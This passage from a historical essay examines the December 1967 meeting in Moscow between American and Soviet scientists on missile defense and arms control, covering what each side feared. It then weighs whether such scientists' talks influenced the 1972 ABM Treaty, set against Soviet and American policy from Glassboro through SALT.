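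The Soviets seem to have spoken most freely outside the formal sessions. Long said one of them had told him over coffee that both countries understood they would not bomb each other. At lunch on the first day, Khvostov told Kissinger that he expected his government to be flexible about the treaty to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, a subject on which his colleagues had just been stern. According to the briefing notes, individual Soviets had said in private that the new American missile defense might really be aimed at them and not at China. In the House of Scientists, where General Gryzlov had a seat in the back row, Shchukin raised the same suspicion only by asking whether the American system would stay limited.

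### What worried the Americans

Doty began by describing the arms race as a spiral in which each side overreacts to the other's weapons and may eventually imagine that the other is planning a first strike. He then asked the Soviets what they thought was driving the race. During the discussion, the Americans described four Soviet programs that worried them.

Rathjens first asked whether the Soviet Tallinn line was meant to stop bombers, missiles or both. He said that without a clear indication from the Soviets, the United States would probably react as if it were both. Officials in Washington had similarly told the group that the United States had to assume the line was a missile defense, although it might not be one.

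Mobile missiles worried the Americans because nobody could count them. The Soviets had just shown a mobile intercontinental missile on parade. Satellites can find a concrete silo, but a missile on a vehicle may be anywhere, and Rathjens said that the United States would almost certainly overreact if it did not know how many there were. Kapitza asked how these missiles differed from Polaris, the American submarine missile, and pointed out that Americans had praised Polaris for years because an attacker could not find it. Rathjens answered that a submarine is large and can be counted while it is being built. Wiesner added that if a factory turned out mobile missiles like sausages, no one could be sure of the total.

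Kapitza had the stronger argument about first strikes. A weapon that can survive an attack gives its owner less reason to fire early, whether it is hidden under the sea or in a forest. The Americans were concerned with arms race stability. If one side cannot count the other's missiles, it may build more of its own as a precaution. Both points are sound, but they conflict, because hiding a weapon makes it both safer from attack and harder to limit by agreement. Rathjens also said he had heard that the Soviet mobile missile was a reaction to American missile defense and asked whether this was true, but nobody answered him.

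The Americans found the fractional orbital bombardment system (FOBS) more sinister. An ordinary intercontinental missile climbs high above the Earth, where distant radars can detect it many minutes before it arrives. A FOBS warhead enters a low orbit, stays below the radars' horizon for most of the way, and drops out of orbit near its target. This shortens the warning but reduces accuracy and payload. Rathjens said that FOBS seemed no more effective against cities than other Soviet missiles, but looked well suited to destroying American air bases before the bombers could take off. Because the United States relied partly on bombers to retaliate, he inferred that the weapon might be meant for a first strike. He said there might be a reasonable explanation, but the Americans had no way of knowing it.

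American officials disagreed in private about how dangerous FOBS was. In the White House memo *Military Significance of Soviet FOBS* (1967), written six weeks before the meeting, one official disputed a colleague's claim that the United States would have no reliable way to detect the weapon until the end of 1969. He wrote that a new kind of radar already covered the Soviet test area very well and that an operational system would follow by February. The scientists had heard something similar at their own briefing. Rathjens did not mention this in Moscow, perhaps because he could not discuss American radars there. The Soviets therefore heard a more alarmed view than some American officials held.

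The Soviet missile build-up, which had no announced end, lay behind all three. A year earlier, McNamara had reported in a draft memorandum to the president, the Department of Defense's *Production and Deployment of the NIKE-X* (1966), that the Soviets were deploying missiles in hardened silos faster than American intelligence had forecast, though no faster than the pessimistic case the Pentagon had planned for. Doty told the meeting that American numbers had levelled off while Soviet numbers were rising fast. Rathjens asked whether the goal was equality or a first-strike capability.

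On the third day Doty said that the United States had about 2,200 delivery vehicles and had published the details of its planned missile defense. He asked whether, if it stayed at that level, there was a point at which the Soviet Union would level off too, and whether the Soviets could imagine a date for it. Millionshchikov said that he would like to look at the question more generally, and that reductions were mainly a matter of confidence.

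The Americans often expressed their fears as predictions of how their own country would overreact. This was candid and avoided accusing anyone. But a general listening from the back row might easily have heard a threat when the Americans said their country would overreact if the Soviets did not explain themselves.

### What worried the Soviets

Germany came up on the first day, in the discussion of the nuclear non-proliferation treaty. The two governments had agreed on most of a draft, but not on who would inspect civilian nuclear plants. The Soviets wanted the International Atomic Energy Agency to inspect them everywhere. West Germany and its neighbors preferred to rely on Euratom, their own organization. Vasily Emelyanov, a metallurgist and atomic energy official, thought that the West Germans did not want to be controlled. He said they were building plutonium plants and reactors, and no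 one knew what would come next. The Americans offered more innocent explanations. Doty thought that the Germans mainly wanted to monitor French nuclear work through Euratom, and Wiesner called the dispute a matter of tactics. Arbatov disagreed, and said that the American relationship with West Germany worried the Soviet Union. On the third day Blagonravov said that the German desire for nuclear weapons "terrifies us".

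Blagonravov made the most direct statement of fear by any Soviet in the three days, and it was about a nuclear-armed West Germany rather than an American weapon. The Americans had come to discuss missiles and radars. They saw Germany as an ally whose objections had to be managed, and treated it as a problem of treaty drafting. They patiently explained German motives, but nobody asked Blagonravov what he imagined West Germany might do with nuclear weapons, or what would make him less afraid.

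Kapitza said that American bases put the two countries in an unequal position, because the Soviet Union was "surrounded by bases equipped with rockets", in Lebanon, Spain and elsewhere. Several Americans told him that there were no missiles on their foreign bases. Kapitza replied that there were planes, which could carry nuclear weapons, and reminded them of the hydrogen bomb that had gone missing in Spain the year before. Wiesner answered that planes were the least of anyone's worries.

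Kapitza was wrong about Lebanon but less wrong about Spain than the Americans suggested, because American submarines carrying Polaris missiles had used the Spanish port of Rota since 1964. He was still right that weapons close to a country's borders have less far to travel and leave less time to react. FOBS bothered Rathjens for the same reason. A few minutes earlier, Rathjens had worried about losing American bombers on the ground, so bombers almost certainly mattered more than Wiesner now suggested. Both sides were describing an attack that would come with too little warning, though nobody at the table mentioned the similarity.

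Shchukin's worry about missile defense is harder to interpret. On the first day, Wiesner said that if both sides had no offensive missiles, a defense might be a good thing, because it could deal with a few weapons built in secret. If each side kept a minimum deterrent, he said, a defense would be extremely unsettling. Shchukin objected that nobody could safely abolish offensive weapons and keep defenses, because a defense might have "a dual capability" and serve offensive purposes.

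Shchukin may have meant that a country could turn interceptors into attacking missiles, since interceptors at the time were rockets with nuclear warheads. Wiesner understood him this way and agreed that inspectors would be needed to prevent it. But on the third day Shchukin returned to the subject and asked to what level missile defenses should be reduced so that they would have no dual capability. Interceptors can be converted at any level, so his question makes more sense if he was thinking of a defense that becomes useful to an attacker once it is large enough to stop a weakened retaliation. If so, a general who oversaw weapons programs was now raising the same danger that the Americans had described at Udaipur. Nobody asked him what he meant, and Kapitza spoke next, about the bases.

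Vietnam took up more time than any of these. It filled the second day and much of the third morning, and accounts for 14 of the 44 pages of discussion. Arbatov feared that the United States would carry the war into Laos, Cambodia and North Vietnam. Millionshchikov said he personally could not imagine an arms agreement while one side was doing something that might lead to a military confrontation. Wiesner talked about reducing the bombing gradually and said seven bombs were better than ten. Khvostov replied that he had been bombed during the war himself, that he saw no significant difference between seven and ten, and that the solution was to go to zero.

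The Soviets also treated Vietnam as evidence about American character. Kissinger disputed the idea that great powers follow some deep design, saying that governments usually carry on with what they are doing because bureaucracy and inertia make it easier than stopping. He seems to have intended this as reassurance, but it gave Millionshchikov a new reason to doubt that the United States could keep a promise. Millionshchikov said the next day that confidence depends on a government's intentions and its ability to carry them out, and that the Americans appeared to be telling him that some of their leaders were reluctant to overcome their own bureaucracy.

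Soviet anger over Vietnam was plainly genuine, but the war also gave Soviet leaders a useful reason to wait while their missile force caught up. Kapitza brought up the war again on the third morning, when the agenda called for something else, and Vinogradov, a geochemist, admitted that he was struggling to restrain himself. But as Doty pointed out, the two governments were negotiating the non-proliferation treaty despite the war. According to the U.S. State Department's historians, the Soviet leaders delayed official arms talks by linking them to settlements in Vietnam and the Middle East, yet by August 1968 the two governments were about to announce talks with neither conflict settled.

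### Ruina asks for real apprehensions

On the third day Ruina tried to get past general statements. He said the Americans had explained what they found unsettling and now wanted to hear which technical developments worried the Soviets. Neither side, he said, should have to fear that the other was developing a first-strike capability. He proposed that they go through the list of weapons one by one and tell each other "what our real apprehensions were".

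Kapitza answered first and spoke about the reliability of systems. He said the major power failure in the eastern United States two years before had shown how one fault can disable an advanced society. He compared a bomb in a vital place to a knife in the heart, and a bomb elsewhere to a knife in the shoulder. He concluded that highly developed countries such as the United States were more vulnerable than less developed ones.

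This reply was about America's weaknesses, although the question was about Soviet fears. Doty still took it seriously and agreed that American cities were more exposed. Rathjens then set an example by listing what troubled him about the Tallinn line, the build-up and FOBS, and ended with what the note-taker called an earnest plea for more information about Soviet objectives. Shchukin then asked about dual capability and Kapitza complained about the bases, so Ruina got two indirect answers.

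Wiesner replied at length, and Millionshchikov then called the matter extremely interesting and suggested taking it up at another meeting. Ruina pressed on, saying they should discuss both the bases in Spain that worried Kapitza and the Soviet FOBS. He suggested that the group might be too large and that a few people should work through the details at a blackboard. He also wanted to discuss what each side could do as well as what it intended, because he would be just as worried if the United States developed a first-strike capability as if the Soviet Union did.

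The Soviets never explained the purpose of the Tallinn line, FOBS or the mobile missiles, and they never said how many missiles would be enough. One reason for their silence was the observers behind them. Some of the scientists may also not have known the answers, since Soviet military secrets did not circulate freely even among academicians, although Shchukin surely knew a good deal. And naming the American weapons they feared most would have shown the Americans which of those weapons were effective. The Americans risked less by discussing their own fears because, as Rathjens said, public debate in the United States had already revealed most of what they thought. Doty could hand out copies of McNamara's September speech, but there was no comparable Soviet text for him to request.

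The Americans themselves then helped to set the request aside. After lunch the two sides drew up a list of questions for future study, and Ruina proposed starting with Rathjens's points, including the need to clarify Soviet intentions. Wiesner demurred, and Long suggested asking instead what the components of a strategic balance were. The final list, which Doty and Millionshchikov revised together, covers limits on defenses, types of control, stages of reduction and units of measurement, but has no question about what either side feared. In a letter to Millionshchikov of 7 December, Doty (1967) had proposed a similar topic for the agenda, "overreaction by each side to technological uncertainties and misreading of intent". Millionshchikov had opened the meeting on the first morning by accepting the American agenda, but then read out a different one without that item.

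Wiesner probably objected for a practical reason. A question about Soviet intentions would have sounded like an accusation, and Millionshchikov could not have taken it back to his colleagues as a subject for joint study. Numbers and radars were safer subjects, and governments could negotiate about them later.

### Who spoke of a first strike

Doty was the first to mention a first strike. In his opening analysis, he said that stability required both sides to have a secure second-strike capability and neither to have a first-strike capability. Ruina raised it next, when discussing American MIRVs, and again when he asked about apprehensions. Rathjens raised it when discussing the Soviet build-up and FOBS. No Soviet participant uses the term in his own remarks anywhere in the minutes, including both appendices.

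The Soviet side came closest to this in writing. The third question on the final list was whether both countries could agree to possess "only a second strike capability". The idea was Doty's, but Millionshchikov left it in when the two revised the list together.

The Soviets probably did worry about a surprise attack. Germany had attacked them without warning in 1941, and Kapitza's remarks about bases, and possibly Shchukin's about defenses, make most sense as fears of the same kind. They may have avoided the American term because it belonged to an American theory of deterrence that their government had not accepted. According to the record, the Americans told the Soviet scientists in Moscow that missile defense should make them fear a first strike, but the Soviets did not say that it did.

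The Americans voiced other fears on the Soviets' behalf. Ruina had explained why MIRVs might look threatening, a worry that no Soviet expressed. Long said that if he were a Soviet citizen, he would want to know what the American missile defense could do and what intentions lay behind it. Speaking for the Soviets showed that the Americans took Soviet security seriously, and it let the Soviets agree just by nodding. It also made it harder to find out what the Soviets actually thought.

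### How far each side had moved

The Soviets responded most warmly to a change in the American position. At Udaipur in 1964, the Americans had asked for a ban on missile defense alone. The discussion paper Wiesner brought to Moscow, reproduced as an appendix to the minutes, conceded that the Soviets had always preferred to limit offensive and defensive weapons together and agreed that this was the practical problem to work on. Khvostov called this a new development, very different from Udaipur. Shchukin, who thought it had been unnatural to separate the two, found the change interesting and hopeful.

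The Soviets had some reason to think that the Americans had adopted their position. In *On Libya, Antimissile Defense, as Well as Other Autobiographical Events*, the Soviet diplomat Timerbaev (2023) recalls that Moscow told its ambassador in Washington, Anatoly Dobrynin, to explore such a package in March 1966. William Foster, the head of the American arms control agency, showed little enthusiasm. Meanwhile, Soviet leaders continued to publicly oppose limits on missile defense, as Kosygin did at Glassboro.

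The Soviet position had also changed, although no Soviet participant said so. Millionshchikov's agenda included "ways of reducing ABM systems and keeping them thin", which treated missile defense as something to restrain. In 1964 he had told the Americans that he would promise Soviet citizens a defense that let them sleep at night. He now recalled hearing Ruina's proposal in 1964. He said the Soviets had rejected it without even thinking it necessary to analyze it, because they could not separate defense from offense and because memories of the Second World War were too vivid. He said a ban on defenses was something "we could not put to our own public, let alone to ourselves".

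This recollection fits awkwardly with Gell-Mann's story that Millionshchikov sought him out in the summer of 1964 to say that the American paper was "not so crazy", because in 1967 Millionshchikov described the Americans as having changed. It does not disprove the story, since Millionshchikov was unlikely to mention a private doubt in front of General Gryzlov's colleagues. Von Hippel writes that Millionshchikov and Artsimovich later helped to persuade their government, but the December minutes support only the claim that Millionshchikov was by then willing to discuss limits.

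The Soviets did not accept the central American argument, that defenses lead a rival to improve its offensive weapons. Blagonravov said everybody would welcome a screen in the atmosphere that no missile could penetrate, but no real defense is perfect, so its effect on the offense needs analysis. He argued that engineers would go on improving the range, accuracy, destructive power and reliability of offensive missiles with every scientific advance, whatever the other side did about defense. He conceded that defenses could affect the number of missiles. Shchukin agreed with him on both points and repeated at length his argument that improving defenses was perfectly moral at every level of armament.

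Rathjens had already offered a counterexample. The United States was putting multiple warheads, known as MIRVs, on its new Poseidon submarine missile and on its land-based missiles, which he called a response to missile defense, perhaps an excessive one. MIRVs do not fit Blagonravov's distinction very well, because they improve the quality of a missile and also increase the quantity of warheads. But Blagonravov and Shchukin's view had some basis. Engineers do improve weapons for their own reasons, and MIRVs were useful for hitting more targets as well as for getting past interceptors. The United States kept deploying them after the 1972 treaty had removed most of the defense they were meant to penetrate.

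Shchukin also found a weakness in the American idea of a thin defense. He said the Americans seemed to call a system thin if it did not affect the balance between offense and defense. But such a system would be "a cobweb" that gave no protection against a missile attack, and he questioned the point of building it. The Americans could reply that it would still stop a few Chinese missiles. Shchukin could answer that a defense against third parties was bound to be ambiguous. American critics saw the same problem in Sentinel.

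The sharpest exchange of the three days was about thin missile defenses. Doty said that those who had first developed missile defense, meaning the Soviets, should have considered whether it would make a small deterrent untrustworthy and so block the reductions they wanted. Artsimovich replied that the Soviets did not distinguish between thin and thick defenses, and that perhaps those who had invented the distinction should have thought about it. When Wiesner asked whether Millionshchikov really wanted to discuss keeping defenses thin, Millionshchikov said yes, but added that "our information is also too thin".

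Doty suggested that each side have the same number of interceptors and radars, few enough not to disturb the balance, which would avoid the need to define the word. Wiesner thought the two countries could agree even while their offensive forces were still large, if their defenses were very limited. Millionshchikov said he was not ready to discuss this in detail but that Wiesner's point deserved careful study.

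The two delegations also disagreed about what would make any agreement possible. Blagonravov and Millionshchikov saw a lack of trust as the main obstacle, which the Vietnam War had made worse. Wiesner answered that trust mattered but no responsible government could rest its security on it. He said they had to ask how an arrangement would work without trust, or they might design one that endangered both sides. Millionshchikov granted that agreements can build confidence, but he thought the war had undone whatever the partial test ban treaty of 1963 had achieved.

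He would not yet take the American questions to his government. He said that if he recommended them to a Soviet leader, he would be examined like a student, and he did not like being asked things he could not answer. At the end of the meeting he asked everyone to say nothing to the press, described the talks as purely academic, and repeated that the questions were not ready for the governmental level.

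## Whether the talks shaped the 1972 ABM Treaty

The Soviet Union signed a treaty banning nationwide missile defenses less than four and a half years after Millionshchikov told the Americans in Moscow that their questions were not ready for governments. American scientists had been urging such a ban on their Soviet colleagues since 1964, and they probably helped bring it about, mostly by getting officials in Moscow to study the idea early. But the Soviet government had several other good reasons to sign, and there is little evidence that any scientist changed a Soviet leader's mind.

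### What Kosygin wanted at Glassboro

Johnson and Kosygin met at Glassboro on 23 and 25 June 1967. The best-known story about the summit is McNamara's recollection of Kosygin turning red and pounding the table, which makes Kosygin sound as if he would never limit missile defense. American records from the time give a different impression. *Paper Prepared by the Executive Secretary of the Department of State (Read)*, a summary probably from early 1968, reports that at lunch on the first day Kosygin asked what mankind would gain if the two countries banned ABM systems but went on developing "defensive weapons", which must be a slip for "offensive". He said he would agree with McNamara if McNamara considered both kinds of weapon together, and McNamara answered that he had meant both.

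The American argument about cost did shock Kosygin. McNamara had said in a recent speech that offensive weapons were cheaper than defensive ones. Kosygin complained about this repeatedly and took it to mean that the Americans favored a commercial approach to the problem. Relative cost was the second premise of the argument at Udaipur, but Kosygin seems to have heard it as putting a price on lives.

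Johnson kept asking when and where McNamara could meet Soviet experts. On the second day, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*, Kosygin offered to come back from Moscow with a delegation of his own experts, but said he saw no real possibilities while the Vietnam War continued and the Middle East remained unsettled.

Kosygin's terms were close to the package of offensive and defensive limits that Moscow had told Ambassador Dobrynin to explore in March 1966. So between early 1964 and early 1966, the Soviet government had apparently moved from finding a ban unthinkable to naming its conditions. The SADS meeting of December 1967 came too late to cause that change. The meetings of 1964 came early enough, but according to minutes kept by the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, Doty expressed regret in December 1967 that the two groups had not been in close contact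 for the previous three years. If the scientists changed Soviet policy between 1964 and 1966, they did so with limited contact.

### From Glassboro to the treaty

The officials who briefed the American scientists before the Moscow trip had hoped it would bring the Soviets to official talks. Six months after the trip, on 1 July 1968, the two governments announced that they would negotiate limits on both offensive missiles and missile defenses. The scientists can claim little credit for the announcement itself, which Timerbaev attributes to an exchange of messages between Johnson and Kosygin that the Americans began. In August, Soviet-led troops invaded Czechoslovakia, and the talks did not take place under Johnson. The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) opened in Helsinki in November 1969, with Nixon as president and Kissinger as his national security adviser.

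By then Nixon had his own missile defense program, Safeguard, to protect. It might eventually have had twelve sites, but Congress nearly rejected it. In *The Secret History of The ABM Treaty, 1969-1972*, a collection of declassified American documents with commentary, Burr (2001) reports that Vice President Spiro Agnew broke a tie in the Senate over the program in August 1969.

In the first round of SALT, the chief Soviet negotiator, Vladimir Semenov, expressed concern that missile defenses were destabilizing. Kissinger told Nixon in January 1970 that the Soviets most likely wanted a limited system that could stop an attack by a third country. Nixon wrote on the memo, "This is what they will insist on." In April the Americans offered several options, including one that would have let each country defend only its capital. Burr suspects that the White House expected the Soviets to refuse this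 option, which would have strengthened its case to Congress for more Safeguard sites. But the Soviet delegation showed interest in the option before the end of the month, and in August it strongly reaffirmed its choice.

Nixon and Kissinger were now asking Congress for money to defend missile fields while offering the Soviets a treaty that would forbid such defenses. They spent much of the next year and a half trying to replace that offer with a better one.

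| Date | Who proposed it | American sites | Soviet sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 1970 | United States | 1 (Washington) | 1 (Moscow) |
| August 1970 | United States | 0 | 0 |
| March 1971 | United States | 4 | 1 |
| July 1971 | United States | 3 | 1 |
| August 1971 | United States | 2 | 1 |
| September 1971 | Soviet Union | 2 | 2 |
| May 1972 | Treaty | 2 | 2 |
| 1974 | Protocol to the treaty | 1 | 1 |

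The July and August proposals let each country choose whether to defend its capital or its missile fields, but the Soviets were already committed to defending Moscow. They thought it was absurd for the Americans to have four sites to their one, and asked why the Americans would not stick with defending the capitals.

The other dispute was over whether an agreement should also cover offensive missiles, and the two governments had swapped positions on it. At Glassboro Kosygin had refused to discuss defenses alone. In December 1970 the Soviets formally proposed an agreement on defenses alone, leaving offensive weapons for later, and Nixon insisted on both. Garrity and Mahan, in *Nixon and Arms Control*, describe how Kissinger raised the matter privately with Dobrynin, without telling the secretaries of state and defense. On 9 January 1971 Kissinger offered to accept a treaty on missile defense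 if the Soviets would stop building new launchers for intercontinental missiles while talks on those missiles continued. By 10 February Dobrynin had confirmed that the Politburo agreed in principle, and on 20 May Nixon announced the deal.

Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet party leader, signed the results in Moscow in May 1972. An interim agreement froze some categories of offensive missile for five years. The ABM Treaty had no expiry date, and these were its main limits:

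- Neither country could defend its whole territory. Each could have one site to protect its capital and one to protect a field of intercontinental missiles, with no more than 100 interceptors at each.
- Neither could develop, test or deploy ABM systems based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers on land.
- Neither could give its air-defense missiles or radars the ability to stop ballistic missiles, which was what the Americans had feared the Tallinn line could do.
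- New early-warning radars had to stand on the edge of the country and face outward, where they would be of little use for guiding interceptors across the interior.
- Each country would check on the other with its own satellites and similar means, and a joint commission would deal with complaints.

The Soviets defended their capital, and the Americans defended a missile field at Grand Forks. Neither country built the second site that the treaty allowed, and the 1974 protocol limited each to one.

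The treaty closely resembles Doty's December 1967 proposal that each country have the same small number of interceptors and radars. But the resemblance is weak evidence that anyone was working from his idea, because the table shows that the negotiators haggled over what each country had already started to build. Harold Brown is a better link between the talks and the treaty. He had found Ruina's four-page paper a little intriguing when he was Ruina's superior at the Pentagon. He was a senior member of the American SALT delegation, and by 1971 he preferred a complete ban on missile defenses.

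### Evangelista's case for the scientists

Matthew Evangelista, a political scientist at Cornell University, has made the fullest case that the talks changed Soviet policy. Evangelista, in *Unarmed Forces*, published in 1999, used Russian archives and interviews with people on both sides. He concludes that movements such as Pugwash at times played a crucial role because they supplied information and ideas to a closed society. Abrams (2001), in a review of *Unarmed Forces*, called the argument powerful and praised the care with which Evangelista compared it with other explanations. Applied to the ABM Treaty, it has four steps:

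1. American scientists persuaded Soviet scientists that missile defense was dangerous.
2. Those Soviet scientists had access to political leaders.
3. They used this access to argue for limits.
4. The leaders accepted limits because of what they heard.

The evidence for the first step is fairly good, at least for Millionshchikov. In January 1964 he called the American paper crazy, but by December 1967 he was proposing a discussion of how to keep defenses thin. The Americans had put their case to him more than once, which is the obvious explanation for the change. But two of his colleagues at the 1967 meeting still rejected the central American claim that defenses drive improvements in offensive missiles.

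Soviet citizens could also reach the American conclusion without meeting any Americans. Evangelista found scientists and others who turned against missile defense by thinking about it and reading American articles. Kirill Novikov, who ran the international organizations division of the Soviet Foreign Ministry, may have been another. Timerbaev, who worked for him, says Novikov knew that an effective defense of Soviet territory was virtually impossible and that trying to build one would provoke the other side to add offensive weapons. That is most of the Udaipur argument, but Timerbaev does not say Novikov got it from a scientist.

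Still, an American could earn more trust in person than through an article. An American article against missile defense argued from American interests, and a Soviet reader might well suspect that what suited the United States would hurt the Soviet Union. In December 1967 Wiesner told the Soviets that he and Ruina had given the same advice to their own government, and mentioned that he had attacked the Sentinel decision in *Look*, a popular magazine. His public opposition to his own country's system would have made him easier to believe when he asked the Soviets to give up theirs.

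The second step is the best supported. Millionshchikov was vice-president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences and had been deputy director of the Kurchatov Institute, the main Soviet nuclear research center. Artsimovich sat on the Academy's governing presidium, according to the National Security Archive's list of participants. Evangelista (2023) says in the lecture slides *Transnational Nuclear Arms Control during the Cold War* that Soviet leaders respected scientists and gave them privileged access, whereas American scientists had to compete with other groups for access. But Shchukin, who disagreed with the scientists who favored limits, also had access. He had helped design Soviet policy on missile defense and had an office in the Kremlin.

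There is very little evidence for the third step. Evangelista reports that at a Pugwash conference in 1967 a leading Soviet scientist argued for limits on missile defense while a Soviet military official opposed them, and that political leaders learned of the dispute. He also argues that a KGB agent who attended Pugwash could have reported directly to the top leadership. Mstislav Keldysh, the president of the Academy, once argued for a strategy of deterrence at an important meeting on offensive missiles. He gave the Americans lunch on the last day of the 1967 SADS meeting, and he would have talked about arms control with the scientists under him. None of this shows that a scientist told Brezhnev or Kosygin to give up missile defense. Much Soviet advice was secret and some of it was surely never written down, so the lack of a record is only weak evidence against Evangelista's argument, though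 it does not support the argument either.

### The file in the Foreign Ministry

The best evidence that the scientists' conversations reached Soviet policymakers comes from Timerbaev, though his account does not quite fit Evangelista's four steps. He recalls that from about the beginning of 1964, influential Americans began approaching Soviet representatives with the idea that both countries give up missile defense. They spoke to Dobrynin, to the deputy foreign minister Valerian Zorin, and to well-known scholars who took part in Pugwash, among others. Reports of these conversations reached Moscow, and Novikov told Timerbaev to collect them.

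By late 1965 or early 1966 the file held enough material to use. Novikov, who was leaving on vacation, told Timerbaev to find a good moment to show it to Gromyko, the foreign minister, and ask for a thorough official study of the problem. Gromyko understood the point immediately and signed a note to the party's Central Committee almost the next day, after crossing out a three-month deadline in the attached draft order.

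The note caused an uproar. Shchukin summoned Timerbaev to the Kremlin several times and lectured him, asking with some sarcasm how anyone could forbid defense. But in March 1966 Dobrynin received the instruction to sound out the Americans.

In this account, the Soviet scientists mattered even if nobody had persuaded them of anything, because it was enough for them to report that the Americans kept raising the subject. Novikov already believed in limits, and the reports helped him make the case to his minister that the Americans were serious. Timerbaev recalled these events some forty years later, and he was proud of his old chief. But he had no reason to exaggerate the role of Pugwash, which he mentions only in passing, so he is a better witness on this point than the scientists themselves.

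The file also drew on sources other than Pugwash. Nazarkin (2021), in *Negotiations of the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty*, quotes Dobrynin's memoir on what seems to have been the first approach. On 16 January 1964 William Foster, the head of the American arms control agency, told Dobrynin over lunch that both countries could renounce a major ABM system, which he thought would cost at least $15 to $20 billion. The Udaipur conference opened eleven days later, so an American official made the proposal to the Soviets before Ruina and Gell-Mann did.

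### Other reasons to sign

Foster's lunch is a serious difficulty for the fourth step. American officials went on arguing for years that missile defense was dangerous. McNamara told Kosygin so in person and then said it in a published speech, and the American delegation had every opportunity to repeat the argument at SALT. If Soviet leaders came to accept it, they could have learned it from these officials. Evangelista can reply that a Soviet leader would trust his own scientists more than an American secretary of defense, and Kosygin's reaction at Glassboro suggests that McNamara was not a good messenger. This reply is plausible, but nobody has shown that the scientists were more persuasive.

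Soviet leaders may also have concluded that their defense did not work. They had already cut the planned system around Moscow by half. In an August 1970 document that Burr summarizes, CIA analysts thought the Soviets had scaled back their plans because they recognized that a determined attacker could overwhelm the defense or make it use up its interceptors. On this view, the treaty let the Soviets keep the one system they had and give up only systems they could not build, which would explain why they accepted the capital-only option so quickly.

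Losing faith in their own defense would not fully explain why the Soviets wanted a treaty. A government in that position can simply stop building, and it needs a treaty only if it also wants to stop the other side. The Soviets had good reason to want to stop Safeguard, which was, at least on paper, much more ambitious and capable than the Moscow system and would have protected cities in its later stages. In 1964 the Soviets were ahead in missile defense and a ban would have ended their lead, but by 1970 they were about to fall behind. In December 1970 they proposed an agreement on defenses alone, which would have stopped Safeguard without slowing their rapid buildup of offensive missiles.

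This seems to me the hardest rival explanation to answer.

Safeguard posed little threat. In January 1971 two members of Kissinger's staff, Wayne Smith and Helmut Sonnenfeldt, reported that four sites would save only about ten Minuteman missiles in the worst attack they foresaw for 1979. They also thought it "highly unlikely" that Congress would pay for a defense of the whole country. But Soviet planners had to judge the program by its announced goals, and Nixon supported the proposal for four American sites partly because it might make the Soviets worry that Safeguard would grow into a nationwide defense.

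Brezhnev's wish for some agreement must have mattered too. At Glassboro, Kosygin had complained to Johnson that competing demands on his budget left people unsatisfied. Nixon concluded in 1971 that the Soviet military was resisting arms control, while civilian leaders wanted better relations because of their economic troubles and their quarrel with China. That spring, Brezhnev emerged from a party congress as the leading figure in Moscow, apparently in a conciliatory mood. But the Soviets had accepted the capital-only limit a year earlier. A general desire for better relations also does not explain why the two governments agreed to such strict limits on missile defense and such loose ones on offensive missiles.

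Nixon and Kissinger held that Safeguard gave them something to trade and the private channel let them trade it. The order of events supports only part of this. The Soviets had agreed to limit defenses in 1970, months before Kissinger made his offer to Dobrynin. In 1971 he won an accompanying freeze on some offensive missiles, though the Soviets still said they would have preferred an agreement on defenses alone. Kissinger did not remember the capital-only offer as a clever move. "I can't understand how it happened that we accepted NCA," he told Harold Brown in August 1971, using the official abbreviation for a defense of the capital. Burr adds that the two delegations wrote the treaty article by article, and that no secret messages could have replaced their work.

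Congress influenced the outcome as much as the private channel did. Members of Congress doubted that Safeguard would work and worried about the arms race, and Nixon never got full funding. American scientists had made these points in public, as Wiesner did in *Look*. They may well have helped the treaty more by weakening support for missile defense at home than by anything they said in Udaipur or Moscow, but that influence did not depend on talking to the Soviets.

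A Soviet government that doubted its own missile defense, feared the American one and wanted an agreement would probably have accepted some limit even if Pugwash had never existed. The talks most plausibly affected how prepared it was when the American offer came in April 1970. The Soviet delegation responded within weeks, which would have been difficult if Moscow had never studied the question. It had done so because of the file in the Foreign Ministry, and scientists had supplied part of that file.

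### Two Soviet verdicts on Pugwash

Soviet participants gave very different accounts of what Pugwash had achieved. On the last day of the December 1967 meeting, the geochemist Vinogradov complained that governments had yet to carry out a single Pugwash proposal, such as a complete test ban or the non-proliferation treaty. He said that there was trust among the people in the room, but that the proposals had all failed for technical reasons and the participants would have to make an effort in their own countries.

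On 24 September 1972, four months after the ABM Treaty was signed, Millionshchikov drafted a report to the presidium of the Academy on fifteen years of Pugwash. Evangelista, who found the draft in the Academy's archive, says Millionshchikov attributed six agreements to Pugwash proposals: the ABM Treaty, the SALT agreement on offensive missiles, the non-proliferation treaty, the limited test ban, a treaty on seabed weapons and the convention on biological weapons.

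The two assessments differ partly because of when they were made. The non-proliferation treaty opened for signature six months after Vinogradov complained about it, and the two SALT agreements came four years after that. The assessments also differ in what they counted. The limited test ban of 1963 was already in force when Vinogradov spoke, but he wanted a complete ban and gave the limited one no credit. The two men also had different purposes. Vinogradov was urging his colleagues to try harder, while Millionshchikov was describing the work of a movement whose Soviet committee he chaired to the body that oversaw it, at a time when arms control was popular in Moscow.

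His words, as Evangelista translates them, are more careful than the list. He wrote that several proposals "later became subjects of examination at the government level" and that governments used them in working out agreements. He was claiming that Pugwash ideas went into the process, which would be true of the ABM Treaty even if Soviet leaders had signed it entirely for other reasons. Another passage on the slides, which seems to come from the same report, says the meetings mattered because people who knew the problems could "unofficially inform" the government bodies responsible. That fairly describes what happened to the reports in Timerbaev's file. In the published passages, Millionshchikov does not mention persuading Brezhnev or Kosygin to give up missile defense, although he had every reason to mention it in an internal report if he had done so.

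### Belief or borrowed language

By 1970 Soviet negotiators were talking about missile defense much as the Americans at Udaipur had. Semenov called it destabilizing. The Soviets also proposed that the treaty explicitly ban nationwide defenses, and the Americans readily agreed. Evangelista takes such statements as a sign that someone had taught Soviet leaders the argument. But a negotiator who wants a deal has good reason to use the other side's arguments even if he doesn't believe them.

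Officials' use of the scientists' arguments is weak evidence that the talks influenced them, as Kissinger's case shows. He attended the December 1967 meeting in Moscow where Doty, Ruina and Wiesner argued against missile defense. In May 1969 he advised Nixon that a ban on ABM systems was "probably not in our interest", because it would make the Soviets better able to retaliate after an American first strike. He worried that a president might lose his nerve in a crisis if he knew how much damage the Soviets could still do. The scientists, by contrast, believed that the Soviet ability to retaliate kept the peace. Yet in June 1972 Kissinger told members of Congress that limits on defenses would remove a dangerous competition and reduce the incentive to deploy more offensive missiles, as the scientists had argued.

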